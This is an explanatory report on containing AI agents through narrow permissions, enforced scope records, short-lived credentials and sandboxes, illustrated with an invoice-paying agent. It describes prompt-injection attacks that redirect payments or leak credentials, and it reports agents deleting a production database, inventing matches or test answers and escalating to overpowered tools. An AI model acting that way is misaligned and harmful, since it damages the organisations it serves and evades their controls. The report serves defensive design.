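# Containment and bounded operation of AI agents doing real work

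## How AI agents work and how their mistakes cause damage

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching a mailbox or editing a file, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork. Many agents are semi-autonomous, meaning they take many steps without a person approving each one, within limits a person has set. Containment means limiting the damage such an agent can do during ordinary work, through practical measures such as narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, caps on time and spending, and a reliable way to stop it. Most of these measures would also make sense for any worker or program that is usually right but occasionally makes a serious mistake.

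### The agent loop

Imagine a company whose agent pays suppliers. About 200 invoices arrive in a mailbox every day, averaging €200, so the agent handles some €40,000 daily. A person wrote its instruction once: match each invoice to a purchase order and, where the two agree, prepare the payment. For a single invoice the loop goes like this:

1. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model the instruction, a list of the tools it may use and the text of the new email.
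2. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Here it might be a search for the purchase order number on the invoice.
3. The harness either refuses the call or passes it to the company's purchasing system.
4. The harness adds the purchasing system's answer to the text in front of the model.
5. The model produces the next call, perhaps to prepare the payment or to look for a missing page, and the loop repeats until the invoice is done or the model stops to ask a person.

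The model only produces text. When an agent moves money, for example, it does so because the harness passes a call to a bank, so the harness is a natural place to put limits. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" broadly, for all the software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools, tracks its work and affects things outside itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026): the model, the harness, the tools, and the environment where the agent runs. A well-trained model does not make up for a tool with too much power or an environment that exposes too many files.

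A chatbot can use the same model as an agent, but its output goes to a person, who decides what to do with it. A wrong answer about an invoice does no harm until somebody acts on it. An ordinary script acts without a person, and some companies already use scripts to pay invoices. But the programmer fixed the script's steps in advance, so an invoice in an unexpected format usually makes it halt with an error. An agent picks its steps as it goes. In an example from Anthropic, an agent filing travel expenses has a hotel charge rejected, works out that it doesn't know the nightly limit, and offers to find the expenses policy. That flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also means nobody can list beforehand everything the agent might try.

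### How long agents work alone

Most stretches of unattended work are still short. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic timed how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was around 45 seconds, but the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was steady, even when new models came out, so users' habits probably explain part of it. With experience, users moved from approving steps to watching for trouble. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

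Those figures cover one product in a period that is already old for this field. OpenAI has more recent figures on how its own researchers use coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. But OpenAI also found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September report.

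In an extreme case, Anthropic let Claude work "largely autonomously" for 11 days on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which came to 13 million lines. A proof checker can test every line of such a proof, but no comparable tool exists for checking a supplier's invoice.

Another common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It is easy to misread as the agent's running time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation group METR, explains that a horizon describes how hard a task is, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. METR now considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks aren't long enough to test them.

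For the invoice agent, reliability matters more than time horizon. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by that reasoning the agent does a task of a few minutes 200 times a day. If it handles 99% of invoices correctly, it still gets an average of two wrong every day. METR publishes horizons for lower success rates, 50% and 80%, partly because measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks.

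### Three sources of harm

*How we contain Claude across products*, by Anthropic's security engineers, sorts the risks by whether they start with the user, the model, or an outside attacker.

Users can deliberately direct an agent to do harm, but carelessness is more common. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online teaching community DataTalks.Club, described one such case in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He had turned off the prompts that ask for permission, and he overrode the agent's advice to keep a new project separate from his live website. Later he approved a command that removed the site's whole infrastructure, including the database and its automatic backups. The loss came to 2.5 years of data, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026). Amazon's cloud service had another copy, which it took 24 hours to make available,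 and Grigorev restored the site from that. He blames himself rather than the agent, but the agent had also unpacked the live site's configuration records into the working folder without his noticing, which made the command so destructive.

The second source is misbehaviour by the model, meaning a harmful action that no one asked for. For example, the invoice agent might find no matching purchase order, create one itself, and report a successful match. This completes the task in a sense but defeats the purpose of matching. Anthropic has seen Claude models take the same kind of shortcut by searching a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

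In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider places text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, anyone who knows the address of the invoice mailbox can send an email telling the agent that a supplier's bank details have changed and that it should send all open payments to a new account. Fraudsters send similar letters to human clerks, but a language model is particularly vulnerable because it receives both the company's instructions and the attacker's email as text and has no firm internal boundary between orders and information.

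AI agents can cause serious trouble without an attacker. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, counts 188 cases of damage by agents with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data-security software and so has a reason to count generously, which makes the count weak evidence of how common such accidents are.

Preventing failures from each of the three sources requires a different remedy: better-informed users, better-trained models, or filters for hostile text. Limiting the agent's access works against all three. For example, an agent that never holds the password to the main bank account cannot leak it, whoever or whatever caused the attempt. Anthropic makes this argument about credentials in general.

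### The chance of a failure and the size of the damage

Risk has two parts, how likely a failure is and how much damage it does. Anthropic calls the second part the blast radius: the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. A rough formula for the invoice agent keeps the parts separate:

expected loss per day = payments per day × chance that one goes wrong × damage when it does

If the agent makes 200 payments a day and one in a thousand goes wrong, at a loss of €200 each, the company should expect to lose €40 a day. A model ten times as reliable reduces that to €4. Suppose the company responds by letting the agent change suppliers' bank details and draw on an account holding €2 million. If only one payment in a million triggers a failure that empties the account, the expected loss from that failure is €400 a day, ten times the original figure. This daily average also obscures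 that the company would lose the whole €2 million at once, after an average of about 5,000 working days, or 20 years.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real trend. Anthropic reports that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Better training and safeguards made failures less likely, which made wider access seem reasonable, but wider access increased the damage a failure could do. There is a sound argument for accepting some of this added risk, because refusing to use a capable agent means losing the work it could have done.

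It is less certain that the chance of failure keeps falling. More capable models make fewer obvious mistakes, but Anthropic has found that they are also better at reaching a goal in ways nobody thought to forbid. A falling error rate on familiar work doesn't show how often rare, strange failures occur, and those are the failures that wide access makes damaging.

Most of what agents do is still easy to undo. Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents. Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. It classified each call on its own, without access to the customers' wider systems. If those classifications are right, about 8,000 calls in the sample were irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and a completed bank transfer can be just as hard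 to take back.

### What an agent tends to do and what it can do

Some safeguards shape what an agent tends to do, such as training, written instructions, and classifiers, which are smaller models that look for suspicious text or actions. Others, such as permissions, isolation and caps on amounts, limit what the agent is able to do. The company could instruct its agent never to pay more than €1,000 without asking, and the agent will nearly always comply. If the company also builds the harness to refuse any payment above €1,000, the limit will hold whatever the model has just read, provided the programmers built it properly.

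An attacker who keeps trying can get past a model that nearly always resists prompt injection. In a test by Anthropic, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but the rate reached 5–6% with 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures. An attacker can easily send a hundred emails to an invoice mailbox. Some attacks also contain nothing unusual for the model to detect. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a harmful instruction, and the agent sent out confidential credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. The instruction came from the legitimate user and looked like routine work. Anthropic believes that only limits on what the agent could read and where it could send data would have stopped the leak.

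Hard limits, by contrast, allow harmful actions that fall within them. A €1,000 cap allows a fraudulent payment of €900 as well as a correct one. Anthropic had a similar problem when data left one of its products through a destination that the product needed in order to work; the company has since narrowed what may pass. The permissions an agent needs to do useful work always let it do some harm too. Hard limits restrict what harm the agent can do, but within them the company using it depends on the model's judgement and on whoever checks the results.

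### A deleted production database

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for running car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, it was working on the staging environment, a test copy separate from the system that customers use. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

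The hosting company, Railway, gives the best account of the agent's access in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens with narrower access, but Abdelwahab concedes that its process for creating them did not make that option obvious. A person who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used the interface for programs, which deleted the data immediately, and the backups seemed to vanish too.

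Accounts of the final loss differ. The OECD entry lists significant data loss, while Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered all the customer's data. Railway had an interest in reporting a full recovery, but Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery, and the OECD entry dates from only three days after the accident. Most of the harm probably came from the outage and the disruption to the rental businesses, with little or no data permanently lost.

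PocketOS's founder published the agent's later account of the rules it had broken, including by guessing when it should have checked. A model's explanation of its own past action is weak evidence of the cause, because it is more generated text. But this one suggests that the agent had instructions against such behaviour and that they did not prevent it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported that the founder put more weight on the surrounding systems, which allowed one call to erase the data and its backups without a confirmation step.

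His emphasis fits what Railway changed. Deletions through the programming interface and deletions of backups now also wait 48 hours. These changes greatly reduce the damage from an attempted deletion, though they don't make an agent less likely to attempt one. After his own accident, Grigorev similarly added protection against deletion and a nightly copy in storage that has no link to the database. In both accidents, the customer got the data back with the hosting company's help. The invoice company could not count on similar luck, because a backup can't restore money that has gone to the wrong account.

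Someone setting up that invoice agent makes the protective choices in roughly the order of the work. Before the first run, they decide the scope of the task and the permissions it needs, then how to isolate the agent from other systems, then how to limit its running time and spending. Between tasks, they decide what to reset. Once the agent produces payments, somebody has to check them from outside the agent, decide which ones need approval in advance, and watch the agent as it runs, with the ability to stop it. All these limits should be tested before anyone decides to widen them. Banks, hospitals and other organisations that guard against serious mistakes have practices worth borrowing at several of these points, though not all of them suit an agent. The evidence is much better for some protective measures than for others.

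## Setting the task's scope and the agent's permissions

Before the invoice company gives its agent any access, it has to decide what the agent is for. It picks a suitable task, writes the task's limits in a form software can check, and works out which permissions those limits imply. It then issues credentials that carry only those permissions and revokes the credentials when the work ends. The aim is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs.

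### Choosing a task that suits an agent

A task suits an agent best when a person can undo the agent's mistakes, someone can easily check the result, and a single failure can do only limited damage. Payments are hard to undo and can be checked only partly. Anyone can compare an invoice with a purchase order, but neither document shows whether the goods arrived. A company that lets an agent make payments therefore depends heavily on limiting how much money it can lose in one failure.

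OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, suggests asking which outcomes would be irreversible, costly or regulated, and which would be hard to detect afterwards. It also offers a useful measure, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most serious thing an agent can bring about before somebody or something else has to make an independent decision. For the invoice agent, this is a bad draft if it only drafts payments, but a bad payment, repeated until somebody notices, if it also sends them. Both versions do the same reading and matching, so a company can save most of the labour with much less risk by not letting the agent send payments.

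Read-only access is a cautious way to begin. Anthropic points out that an agent that can only read a database can be deployed far more widely than one that can change a live system. The invoice company might let its agent match invoices and report the results for a few weeks while clerks keep paying them. Read-only access still carries risk, because nobody can take back a leaked contract or price list.

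A company also has to state which kinds of action belong to an agent's task, because a cap on amounts won't keep the agent within it. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices aren't held up. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing the subscription means entering a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would probably recognise a new commitment and ask, and an ordinary script would stop, but an agent may infer that the renewal helps with its task.

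### Writing the scope record

Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, proposes giving every run a signed, machine-readable list of permitted targets, forbidden destinations, allowed actions and kinds of data, with an expiry time. The signature is a cryptographic seal that lets the harness detect any change made after a person approved the list. Raftari developed the idea after tests of hacking ability in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached the systems of real organisations, but it suits dull office work just as well. The invoice agent's scope record could look like this:

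| Line | Setting |
|---|---|
| Job | Match invoices to existing purchase orders and pay those that agree |
| May read | The invoice mailbox, purchase orders and the supplier register |
| May do | Send one payment per invoice, for no more than the order's value |
| Payees | Suppliers already in the register, at the bank account listed there |
| Limit | €2,000 per payment |
| May never do | Change bank details, add suppliers, create purchase orders or accept contracts |
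| Ways to stop | Report an invoice as blocked, ask a person, or end the run |
| Expiry | Four hours after the run starts |

The €2,000 limit is ten times the average invoice, so most genuine ones should fit under it. A €1,000 limit would be safer, but it would send more ordinary invoices to a person. The ban on creating purchase orders stops the agent from inventing one to match an invoice. The ban on changing bank details stops a fraudulent email about a supplier's "new account" from redirecting payments, even if the model treats the email as genuine.

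Safe exits are approved ways for an agent to stop and report that it can't finish a task. Raftari argues that a persistent agent with an impossible task and no acceptable way to give up will keep searching, and that the longer it searches, the more likely it is to test its boundaries. For example, an agent that can't find the purchase order for an invoice should be able to report that and count the invoice as dealt with.

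The expiry time makes the whole record a lease, a permission that ends automatically unless somebody renews it. If a run starts at 8:00 and hangs, its permissions are gone by noon even if nobody remembers it. But the lease and the payment limit still allow large losses. The agent handles about 100 invoices in four hours, normally worth some €20,000 in total. A hundred payments at the €2,000 limit would come to €200,000, so the company also needs a cap on total spending.

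For a job that repeats every day, a person can write the record once and spend an afternoon getting it right. People won't do that for every small request, so some researchers have a model draft the limits. In *ToolFence* (2026), a separate model turns the user's request into rules before the agent starts work. That model reads only the request and the approved descriptions of the tools, so a hostile email can't influence the rules, though the model could still misunderstand the request. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. Ordinary code compares each call with a plan made at the start, and only calls that depart from the plan go to a slower reasoning model.

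### Why a limit in the prompt does not bind

The company should put these lines in the agent's instructions, because an agent that knows its limits wastes less time running into them, but the instructions alone won't enforce anything. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to an operating system. It treats the model as an untrusted user who makes requests, and the software that runs the model as the part of the system that grants or refuses them. The agents studied in the paper keep security guidance in text files that become part of the prompt. Such guidance influences what the model writes, but text that the model reads later can override it, and no other component enforces it.

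In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) measured how well three models obey such limits, using 200 tasks that tempted them to use tools outside their role. In one, a data-analysis agent received a message, supposedly from the company's finance chief, demanding an urgent refund. With no guidance, the models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. When the prompt named every permitted tool and forbade the rest, the rate fell to 4% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Uppala then placed a small program between the models and the tools. It showed each model only the tools for its role and checked every call again before passing it on. The rate necessarily dropped to zero, because the models could no longer choose the forbidden tools. In a local test, the program typically took about 1.5 milliseconds to produce the list of tools.

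These percentages probably overstate how often a good current model would disobey. Two of the three models were small, and the main test forced every model to pick a tool, so none could decline. Uppala also ran a test that allowed models to decline, using 100 requests that the permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With only the prompt to restrain it, Claude Haiku 4.5 refrained from calling a tool on 99% of the requests, but Llama refrained on only 13%. Enforcement is still justified because a company can't easily predict whether its model will obey under pressure, and the harness blocks forbidden calls whether it does or not.

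Hiding tools had mixed effects on permitted work. Compared with the prompt alone, success on ordinary tasks rose from 77.9% to 82.1% for Llama but fell from 60.7% to 48.6% for Qwen, although the program never blocked a call the agent was allowed to make.

A prompt can also describe the agent's environment incorrectly. In some of the Anthropic tests that Raftari reviews, the prompt described an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left an outside contractor's environment connected to the internet. Models then gained access to real systems while pursuing what the prompt called an exercise. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and later added checks of the environment before each run.

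### Checking each action against the record

To enforce a scope record, the harness needs a rule that it can apply to every proposed action. Raftari gives one as a product of four terms:

allow = (action is in scope) × (resource is on the list) × (risk is below the threshold) × (lease is valid)

Each term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. If any term is 0, the product is 0 and the harness refuses the action. Suppose a registered supplier sends an invoice for €340 that matches an order. Sending a payment is in scope, the supplier's account is on the list, the amount is under the limit and the run is two hours old, so the product is 1 and the harness allows the payment. If an email asks the agent to change the supplier's account number, the action term is 0. If the agent tries the original payment again after five hours, the lease term is 0.

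The practical advantage of multiplying the terms is that nothing can make up for a failed condition. If the terms were added into a risk score, a very small amount might make up for an unfamiliar payee.

The risk term is the vaguest. Raftari wants operators to set the threshold before a run and test how often it stops legitimate work, but doesn't say how to score an action's risk. For a payment, the amount is a reasonable score. An email to a customer has no such number, so the company might have to classify emails by recipient or by whether they contain an attachment.

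Even a well-chosen limit blocks some legitimate requests. Suppose a company's longtime roofer sends a correct invoice for €2,350 that matches an order a manager approved. The harness refuses the payment because it exceeds the €2,000 limit. The agent should then report the invoice as blocked so that a clerk can pay it. To finish the task, the agent might instead try two payments of €1,175, each under the limit. The record allows only one payment per invoice, but the harness can enforce this only if it keeps count, because it can't detect the split by checking each payment alone.

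The rule also lets some harmful payments through. Suppose a registered stationer invoices €900 for an order of printer paper but delivers only half of it. The supplier is known, the invoice agrees with the order, the amount is small and the lease is valid, so all four terms are 1 and the company pays €450 for paper it never received. Tightening these conditions would not catch the error, because none of them covers what was delivered. The company has to check the agent's work from outside by comparing payments with delivery records.

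Raftari hypothesizes that enforced scope works better than written instructions, but hasn't tested this. Another of the paper's seven hypotheses is that safe exits reduce boundary-testing on unsolvable tasks without hurting performance on solvable ones. Uppala's results support the hypothesis about enforced scope for the choice of tools, but they don't show how well a complete scope record would work over weeks of real business.

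### Turning the record into permissions

Each line of the record should become a rule that the harness or another system can enforce by refusing actions that break it. Read-only access is enough for the mailbox and the purchase orders, but the payment tool needs limits on its inputs as well as on whether the agent may use it. *ToolFence* gives the example of a send_money tool that takes a recipient and an amount. If the harness checks only that the agent may use send_money, the model can still enter any recipient.

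The invoice company could go further and let the model supply only an invoice number and a supplier number, with the harness looking up the bank account in the register. A model that had read a fraudulent email would then have no way to enter the fraudster's account number.

The company should also leave out tools that would merely be convenient for the agent. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents pick the least powerful tool that will do the job. They built 544 simulated scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three broader ones, and checked that every tool could complete the task alone. They also made the narrow tools fail with temporary faults, such as connection errors, to see whether an agent would retry a narrow tool or switch to a broader one. Six of the eleven models used a needlessly powerful tool in over 30% of scenarios. Claude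 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in under 10%.

Failures made the habit worse. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in 5 scenarios, but it turned to one in 13 more after trying one narrow tool, and in another 35 after trying two. The invoice agent could make the same mistake by switching to an available administrator's tool after the purchasing system times out twice.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its use of needlessly powerful tools. In one small Qwen model, such training cut the score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the use of these tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues found that instructions to prefer narrow tools reduced the problem, though less so once tools began to fail. Training aimed at this habit worked better, bringing the rate in one 8-billion-parameter model down to 27%. The low rates of the best models suggest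 that newer ones may have less of a problem, but the company doesn't have to rely on that if it doesn't supply the administrator's tool.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a program that enforces permissions across a whole chain of actions. SEAgent labels agents, tools and databases and tracks how information moves between them. An operator writes rules about which paths are acceptable, and SEAgent uses them to block an action, ask the user or allow it. For example, the invoice company could label its mailbox untrusted and its payment tool sensitive, and require a person's consent whenever information from the mailbox leads to a call to the payment tool.

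SEAgent stopped every attack in the benchmarks that Ji and colleagues used to test protection, and agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it. An earlier system, IsolateGPT, lowered task success by up to 34% in their comparison. These results are encouraging for known attacks on the kinds of task tested. But Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their permissions only in response to hostile input, and Yang and colleagues found agents doing so after only a connection error. The quality of the operator's rules also matters. Because every payment by the invoice agent begins with an email, the mailbox rule would require consent 200 times a day.

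### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Permissions that are reasonable separately can be dangerous together. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could control, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in something the agent reads and get it to collect private data and send it to them. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

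Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule and widened it. Until somebody finds a reliable defence against prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have a person's approval or some other reliable check on its work. The wording about changing something matters for the invoice agent because a fraudulent payment causes harm without leaking data.

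Meta illustrates the choices with an agent that manages someone's email. The agent can read only messages from trusted senders, but then it may miss important messages from strangers. It can work without access to private data, for instance in a test environment, which makes it of little use as a personal assistant. Or it can read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has approved the draft.

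The invoice agent reads email from anyone, looks up confidential purchase orders and moves money, so in its simplest form it has all three properties. The company could accept invoices only through a portal where suppliers log in, but small suppliers may not use it, and an attacker can take over a trusted supplier's account. Without access to the purchase orders, the agent couldn't match invoices to them. Having a clerk approve every payment would take more than three hours a day at a minute each, and would remove much of the reason for having an agent. The scope record therefore restricts the outlet, the option that also remained for the email agent, and lets money go only to registered suppliers at their registered accounts. New suppliers have to wait for a person to add them.

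Another option is to split the work between two sessions. One session reads the email and extracts an invoice number, a supplier number and an amount. A second session, which never sees the email, matches those values and pays. Anthropic notes that a helper agent can isolate untrusted text in this way by returning structured facts. The main agent may then trust those facts too much because they came from the helper rather than from an outsider. An attacker can still choose the amount, so the second session has to check it against the order.

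The rule is a rough guide for dealing with one kind of attack. Meta says it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and an agent with only two of the properties can still do serious harm. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database had access to a sensitive system and could change it, but nobody has reported that it read any hostile text. Meta also concedes that some valuable uses won't fit the rule, such as background work in which asking a person would be disruptive or useless. It gives no measurements of how much the rule reduces an agent's usefulness, so each company has to judge that from its own work.

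### Issuing credentials

A permission takes effect through a credential, such as a password or a token, which another system accepts as proof that a request may go ahead. The token that PocketOS's agent found was far too broad. OpenAI recommends starting instead from the task and issuing credentials that do as little as possible. For the invoice agent's morning run, this could work as follows:

1. The company's scheduling software creates a task token for this run, tied to the harness and to the person responsible for it.
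2. The harness exchanges the task token for short-lived credentials, each of which works on one system. One can read purchase orders, and another can submit payments.
3. The model asks for a payment without ever seeing a credential. If the call passes the checks, the harness adds the credential and sends the request to the bank.
4. When the run ends, the company cancels the credentials. Any that it misses expire with the four-hour lease.

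A fresh credential for each run also makes mistakes easier to trace. If ten runs share an administrator's password, the bank's log can't show which of them sent a strange payment. Raftari therefore rejects shared administrative tokens and, where possible, wants credentials that software can't copy elsewhere.

Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, keeps the user's credentials in the computer's own password store. The agent's code runs in a separate virtual machine, which receives only a token with reduced powers for that session. Anthropic says the user can cancel that token and stay logged in everywhere else. The agent can still misuse whatever the token allows. Similarly, the invoice harness will add the bank credential to any payment that passes its checks, including the payment for the missing paper.

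### The agent's own identity or the user's

The company also has to decide which account the agent uses to make these requests. Letting it log in as the finance manager is quickest, but then it can do everything the manager can, including changing bank details, and the logs attribute its mistakes to the manager. If the company needs to shut the agent out in a hurry, it has to lock the manager out too.

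OpenAI advises giving agents identities separate from those of employees and recording whom each agent acts for. A separate identity starts with no permissions, so the company has to justify each one it adds. But if the agent has permissions that the person instructing it lacks, a junior clerk could ask it to make a payment that the clerk has no authority to make. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, and Ji and colleagues show that it can also happen when one agent passes requests to another.

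Anthropic regards the question as open and thinks the answer may be a blend. One sensible blend is to give the agent its own identity, attach the name of the person it is working for, and allow only actions that both are permitted to take. The invoice agent could never change bank details, even for the finance manager, and could never pay an invoice for a clerk who has no authority over payments. It would sometimes refuse requests that the manager is entitled to make, and the manager would have to do those tasks personally.

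### Withdrawing permissions when their purpose ends

A permission that an agent needs at one point can soon become unnecessary. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies what happens when agents keep such permissions. Santos-Grueiro built PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools and enforces a written contract for each task. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what extra access it may request, what event ends each extra permission, and what the agent may never do.

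In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry the change through to a second. At the start it can use only the first file and its test. When it needs the second file, it sends a request. If the contract allows the request, PORTICO issues a handle, a temporary reference that works only for that file and that kind of access. Once the agent has used the handle to edit the file and the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle and refuses any later attempt to use it. The agent can't extend a permission by claiming it still needs it, because PORTICO acts only on events it can trust, such as the result of a test that it launched itself or a decision by a person.

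Cancelling a handle stops the agent from opening or changing the second file again, but whatever it has already read from the file stays in its conversation.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them. In ten runs, both versions finished the task and stayed within scope. The agent then tried to reread a file after its reason for access had ended. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the other version allowed them. In a scripted test of six attempts to write through an expired permission, PORTICO blocked all six and the other version allowed them. Because the tests set up these attempts, they show that the mechanism works as intended but not how often an agent would misuse a leftover permission unprompted.

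Narrow permissions can reduce the number of tasks agents complete. On a set of coding tasks that often required extra files, agents under PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permitted tools. When PORTICO gave agents only their starting permissions and no way to request more, they completed 21%. The request procedure therefore recovered most of the lost work, and a company that adopts narrow permissions without one would probably see many tasks stall.

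PORTICO did less well in tests on real software projects, where agents completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, compared with all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that ended a permission too soon or gave no way to restore it, and to agents that didn't ask again. In a separate run of 14 tasks on real projects, no agent did anything forbidden, even with full access, so the security benefit on ordinary work may usually be small. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long the contracts take to write.

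The invoice agent does the same few things all day, so most of its permissions can last for the whole run. Extra access should have tighter limits. If an invoice is in dispute, for example, the agent might need to read the company's correspondence with that supplier. That permission should end when the bank confirms the payment or a clerk takes over the case, since the agent can't fake either event. The harness should also recheck every permission immediately before a payment goes out. Otherwise, a payment it approved at 11:59 could wait in a queue and go out after the permission expired at noon.

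## Isolating the agent from other systems

The harness can check a tool call against the scope record, but some tools let the agent run code, and that check can't determine everything the code will do. Suppose a supplier sends its invoice as an oddly formatted spreadsheet, and the invoice agent writes a short script to extract the total. The harness allows scripts, so it runs this one. The script could then open other files on the same computer, interfere with other programs or send data to any address on the internet without making another tool call that the harness could block. A sandbox restricts which files, processes and networks such a program can reach.

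An agent's script can do damage without being malicious. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), an OpenAI engineer recommended treating all code from an agent as untrusted, partly because an overzealous agent may try to take more control of the machine than it should. Anthropic uses a different kind of sandbox for each of its three main agent products, depending mostly on who uses the product and which files the agent needs.

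### A container discarded after each session

A container is a group of processes that the operating system gives their own files and prevents from seeing programs outside the group. When a user asks the chat product claude.ai to analyse a spreadsheet, Anthropic runs the model's code in a container on its own servers. The container's files are deleted when the session ends. The code never runs on the user's computer, so it can't damage anything there.

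An ordinary container's weak point is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which it shares with the host machine. Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, explained in The Stack that a program that exploited a kernel flaw could escape the container and expose the whole machine. Anthropic therefore adds gVisor, a Google tool that intercepts many of the container's requests before they reach the kernel.

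The main drawback of isolation is that the agent is less useful, because it has no lasting workspace and can't open the user's own files. Starting a container also takes time. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) puts the delay at roughly 300 milliseconds for Docker, the most familiar container software, and 200 for gVisor. A coding agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute, each in a new container, would keep its user waiting. The invoice agent could start a new Docker container for each of its 200 invoices and lose only a minute a day.

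This arrangement suits people who hand over a file and want a result back, because the provider makes the technical judgments for them. Before launching the feature, Anthropic spent most of its effort protecting its own servers and isolating customers from one another.

### An operating-system sandbox on the user's machine

Programmers usually want an agent to use the files and tools already on their own computers. At first, Claude Code read files freely and asked permission before every write, command or network connection. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the requests, so Anthropic added a sandbox built on operating system features. A program in the sandbox can read files but can write only within the project folder, and it has no network access by default. These limits reduce the need to ask, and permission requests fell by 84%.

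This kind of sandbox starts quickly. Wang and Zheng report about 30 milliseconds for the tool that Anthropic uses on Linux and about 6 for their own tool, Sandlock. Such a sandbox also protects less, since the agent can still ruin everything in the project folder and shares a kernel with the rest of the user's machine. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the restrictions on each command, and a careless approval or persuasive injected text can lead that program to run a command without them.

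The arrangement therefore suits developers, who can read a command and judge whether to allow it as an exception. Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to make that judgment.

The sandbox also has to be in place before the agent handles anything untrusted. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of a flaw in which Claude Code acted on material in a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic now makes Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads a project's settings.

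### A virtual machine with chosen folders

A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer, with its own kernel and files, and a program called a hypervisor keeps it separate from the real computer. Claude Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, where the code can access the folder the user picks but none of the computer's other files. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, or let the agent edit files without deleting them, which would suit a folder of accounts.

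If a program breaks through the restrictions inside the virtual machine, it still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the rest of the computer. The chosen folder remains exposed, so the user has to be careful about what goes in it.

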